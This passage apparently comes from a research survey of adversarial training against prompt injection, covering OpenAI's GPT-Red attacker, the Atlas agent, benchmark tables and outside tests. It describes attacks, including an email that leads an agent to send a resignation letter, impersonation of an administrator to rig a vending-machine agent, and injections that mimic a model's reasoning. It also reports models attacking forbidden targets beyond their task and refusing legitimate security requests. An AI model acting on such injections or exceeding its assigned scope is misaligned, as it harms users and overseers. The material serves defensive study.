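At this last stage, the generator's weights no longer change in response to the learner. GPT-Red may still tailor an attack through trial runs, but this setup is closer to the AdvGame and MAGIC experiments with frozen attackers than to full self-play. Slower adaptation happens between products, as each new model becomes a target for the next attacker.

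OpenAI's two accounts differ on when it began using GPT-Red's precursors in production training. Wallace and colleagues give GPT-5.2 as the first model, whereas OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-5.3. GPT-5.1 is therefore the baseline without a trained attacker, although it had received other robustness training.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a faster loop. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning proposes an injection, and a simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, several times if necessary. In one resulting attack, an email in the user's inbox caused the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead of writing an out-of-office reply.

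OpenAI then trains updated agents on the new attacks, prioritising those that currently succeed, and it released one such agent to all Atlas users in December 2025. This is a fully adaptive curriculum because the agent's current failures determine what it practises next. The account gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it doesn't show whether the method works. The update also strengthened other safeguards around the model.

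### How strong is the attacker?

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of a public competition in which people had tried to plant instructions for AI agents. GPT-Red had not trained on the scenarios or goals in this test. Against GPT-5.1, it found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. OpenAI doesn't give the number of scenarios.

Part of the gap comes from testing drafts on the defender. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it couldn't test its drafts and much better when it could, and that GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't generate. For training, such gaps in coverage matter more than the success rate.

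In a second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried three times to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones. GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. This test covered only one system, but it shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live agent.

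### Attacks kept out of training

Wallace and colleagues kept several kinds of attack out of GPT-5.6's training to see how far its resistance extended.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Training used only the weaker half | Resisted more than 50% |
| Unused datasets | Tasks and scenarios within familiar domains | Resisted more than 50% |
| Coding agents | The whole domain | Resisted more than 50% |
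| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Scenarios and goals | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition | Authors and scenarios | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

The best result in the first three tests was 89%. These tests use attacks or settings that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, so the figures don't estimate how often GPT-5.6 would fail in ordinary use. The coding result is the best evidence about transfer, because neither the task nor the tools had appeared in the injection training. But GPT-Red also wrote the attacks in the coding test, so a model that had learned to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks would have an advantage.

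Only the last test used attacks by people, and those people weren't attacking GPT-5.6, so they couldn't change their approach when it resisted. Given the advantage that He and colleagues found for adaptive attacks, a perfect score on old attacks is weak evidence about what a determined person could do.

The largest gain came on attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning, so that the model mistakes a planted command for its own plan. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this type of attack. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Adversarial training is supposed to work this way, with the generator finding a serious weakness and later models mostly losing it.

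Wallace and colleagues also ran one controlled comparison, training a smaller GPT-5-series defender against three kinds of attacker: an ordinary model told to write attacks, the same kind of model given practice runs, and a model trained by self-play. The defender improved fastest and furthest with the self-play attacker when tested on direct injections absent from its training. This is the best evidence that training the attacker improves the defender, but it covers only direct injection and a smaller model than the ones OpenAI sells.

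### Gaps and faulty graders

GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and requests that break content rules, all of which Wallace and colleagues list as areas for future work. The validity rules also leave a gap in coverage, because they normally let GPT-Red edit only one tool response or a small set of files. The defender therefore gets little or no practice against an attacker who controls, for example, both an email and a web page and splits an instruction between them.

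The grader also introduces errors. Many of the direct-injection tasks use code to check whether the defender has broken a rule. In one, the rules forbid emoji, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The code counts the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often use ambiguous cases like this as tricks.

This is an example of the theory's judge problem in a production system. The attack is valid under the rules and earns a reward, but the defender has done nothing a developer would want to correct. Training on it could teach a model to avoid answering in Chinese whenever someone has banned pictograms. One of the direct-injection benchmarks consists of these edge cases, so some of GPT-5.6's gain on it may come from learning the grader's quirks.

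OpenAI says that it tested for over-refusal and that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected, but its announcement gives no over-refusal rate, so the claim is hard to compare with the academic results.

### Results for later OpenAI models

GPT-5.6 has three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time, and indirect attacks 3.77% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for its next flagship, for which OpenAI continued the GPT-Red training. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) and 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news article on the same release, give figures for two other GPT-6 models.

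| Model | Direct attacks resisted | Indirect attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.95% | 96.23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 97.06% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% | 97.13% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.79% | 95.80% |

Direct injections almost never succeed in these tests. Indirect injections, the greater danger for an agent that reads other people's documents, still sometimes do, and progress against them is uneven. They succeeded 4.20% of the time against GPT-6 Luna, compared with 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. The newer model may be more vulnerable, or the test may have changed, since OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its datasets and graders change over time.

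In tests of whether a model respects restrictions such as access warnings, the GPT-6 models sometimes mistook the restriction for a prompt injection, according to 鲍's account of OpenAI's findings. OpenAI treats this as a problem with the tests, but it might also be a side effect of adversarial training. A model that has practised ignoring hostile text in tool outputs could come to ignore a genuine warning that arrives the same way. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

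OpenAI used a better test design for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to draw out harmful help. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. The attackers in its multi-turn tests were also new to Astra and could adjust their approach after each answer. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test, so its resistance to jailbreaks extends at least somewhat beyond the attackers it trained with.

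### Why the cause remains uncertain

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI also changed the mix of pretraining data and the grading in reinforcement learning, and Astra is a more capable model. Any of these differences could help Astra recognise a planted instruction. In the table, GPT-6 Sol and Astra let through 2.87% and 0.21% of indirect attacks respectively, although both trained with the GPT-Red approach, which also suggests that other factors affect the rate.

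To separate the causes, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the generator's attacks and one without. This would be expensive at production scale, and the company would have no use for the weaker copy. Wallace and colleagues' small experiment is the nearest substitute.

Developers' reports show that self-play can scale to a large production training run without collapsing, which the small academic experiments couldn't establish. They also document failures that appear only in systems with real tools.

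### Reports from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, states that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside testing company. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate for a single attempt, 200 attempts would produce 0.8 successes on average, so a persistent attacker would still have a fair chance.

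Success rates can vary considerably with the number of attempts and the type of agent. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic published results for four kinds of agent, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card did not separate results by kind of agent or show how success rates change over repeated attempts.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refused malicious requests much more reliably in coding tests related to cybersecurity. However, it also refused more of the legitimate requests in those tests. It is unclear from these results whether an adversarial generator contributed to any of these changes.

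Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's work as an example of adversarial training, in which attacks come from people, from models prompted to write them, or from real use. They place a 2025 paper on defending Google's Gemini among earlier efforts that either prompted an attacker or trained one on a few narrow goals. They say GPT-Red is new mostly in the range of its training tasks and the computation behind it.

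### What outside testers found

Gray Swan's tests of Astra, which used 1,810 attacks selected from public competitions in early 2026, provide a partial check on OpenAI's figures. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts per scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the improvement extends beyond attacks written by GPT-Red.

Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is smaller in Gray Swan's tests than in OpenAI's own indirect tests. If each of 15 attempts succeeded independently at the rate in OpenAI's tests, an attacker would break GPT-5.6 Sol at least once in 44% of scenarios and Astra in 3%, a fourteenfold fall. Gray Swan's figures fell only about threefold. The comparison is rough because repeated attempts at one scenario aren't independent and the two sets of scenarios differ, but it suggests that Astra improved most against the kind of attacker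 it had trained with. The Astra version that Gray Swan tested also had safeguards enabled, which may account for part of its lead.

Another outside test contradicts OpenAI's results more directly, although it measured unauthorised actions rather than prompt injection. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports the opposite ranking. In the institute's simulated hacking exercises, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off, Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

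OpenAI had acknowledged that testing with two planted targets gave limited evidence about other situations. It also says it built no training scenarios to match this test, so the disagreement between the two tests' results doesn't necessarily mean that Astra was trained for this one. Both tests measure whether a model stays within its assigned task, and a developer who published only one result would give readers the wrong impression of how general it was.

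Resistance can also weaken from one model to the next. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's statement that it adjusted how readily both GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after noticing that their resistance to jailbreaks had declined. In biological safety, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early GPT-6.2 Astra that, with the external classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, unlike earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra.

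Versions with full production safeguards refused these requests throughout, so the classifiers compensated for the model's weakness. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated model that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers. Because the same test had exposed the weakness, this result doesn't show whether the correction extends to other dangerous requests.
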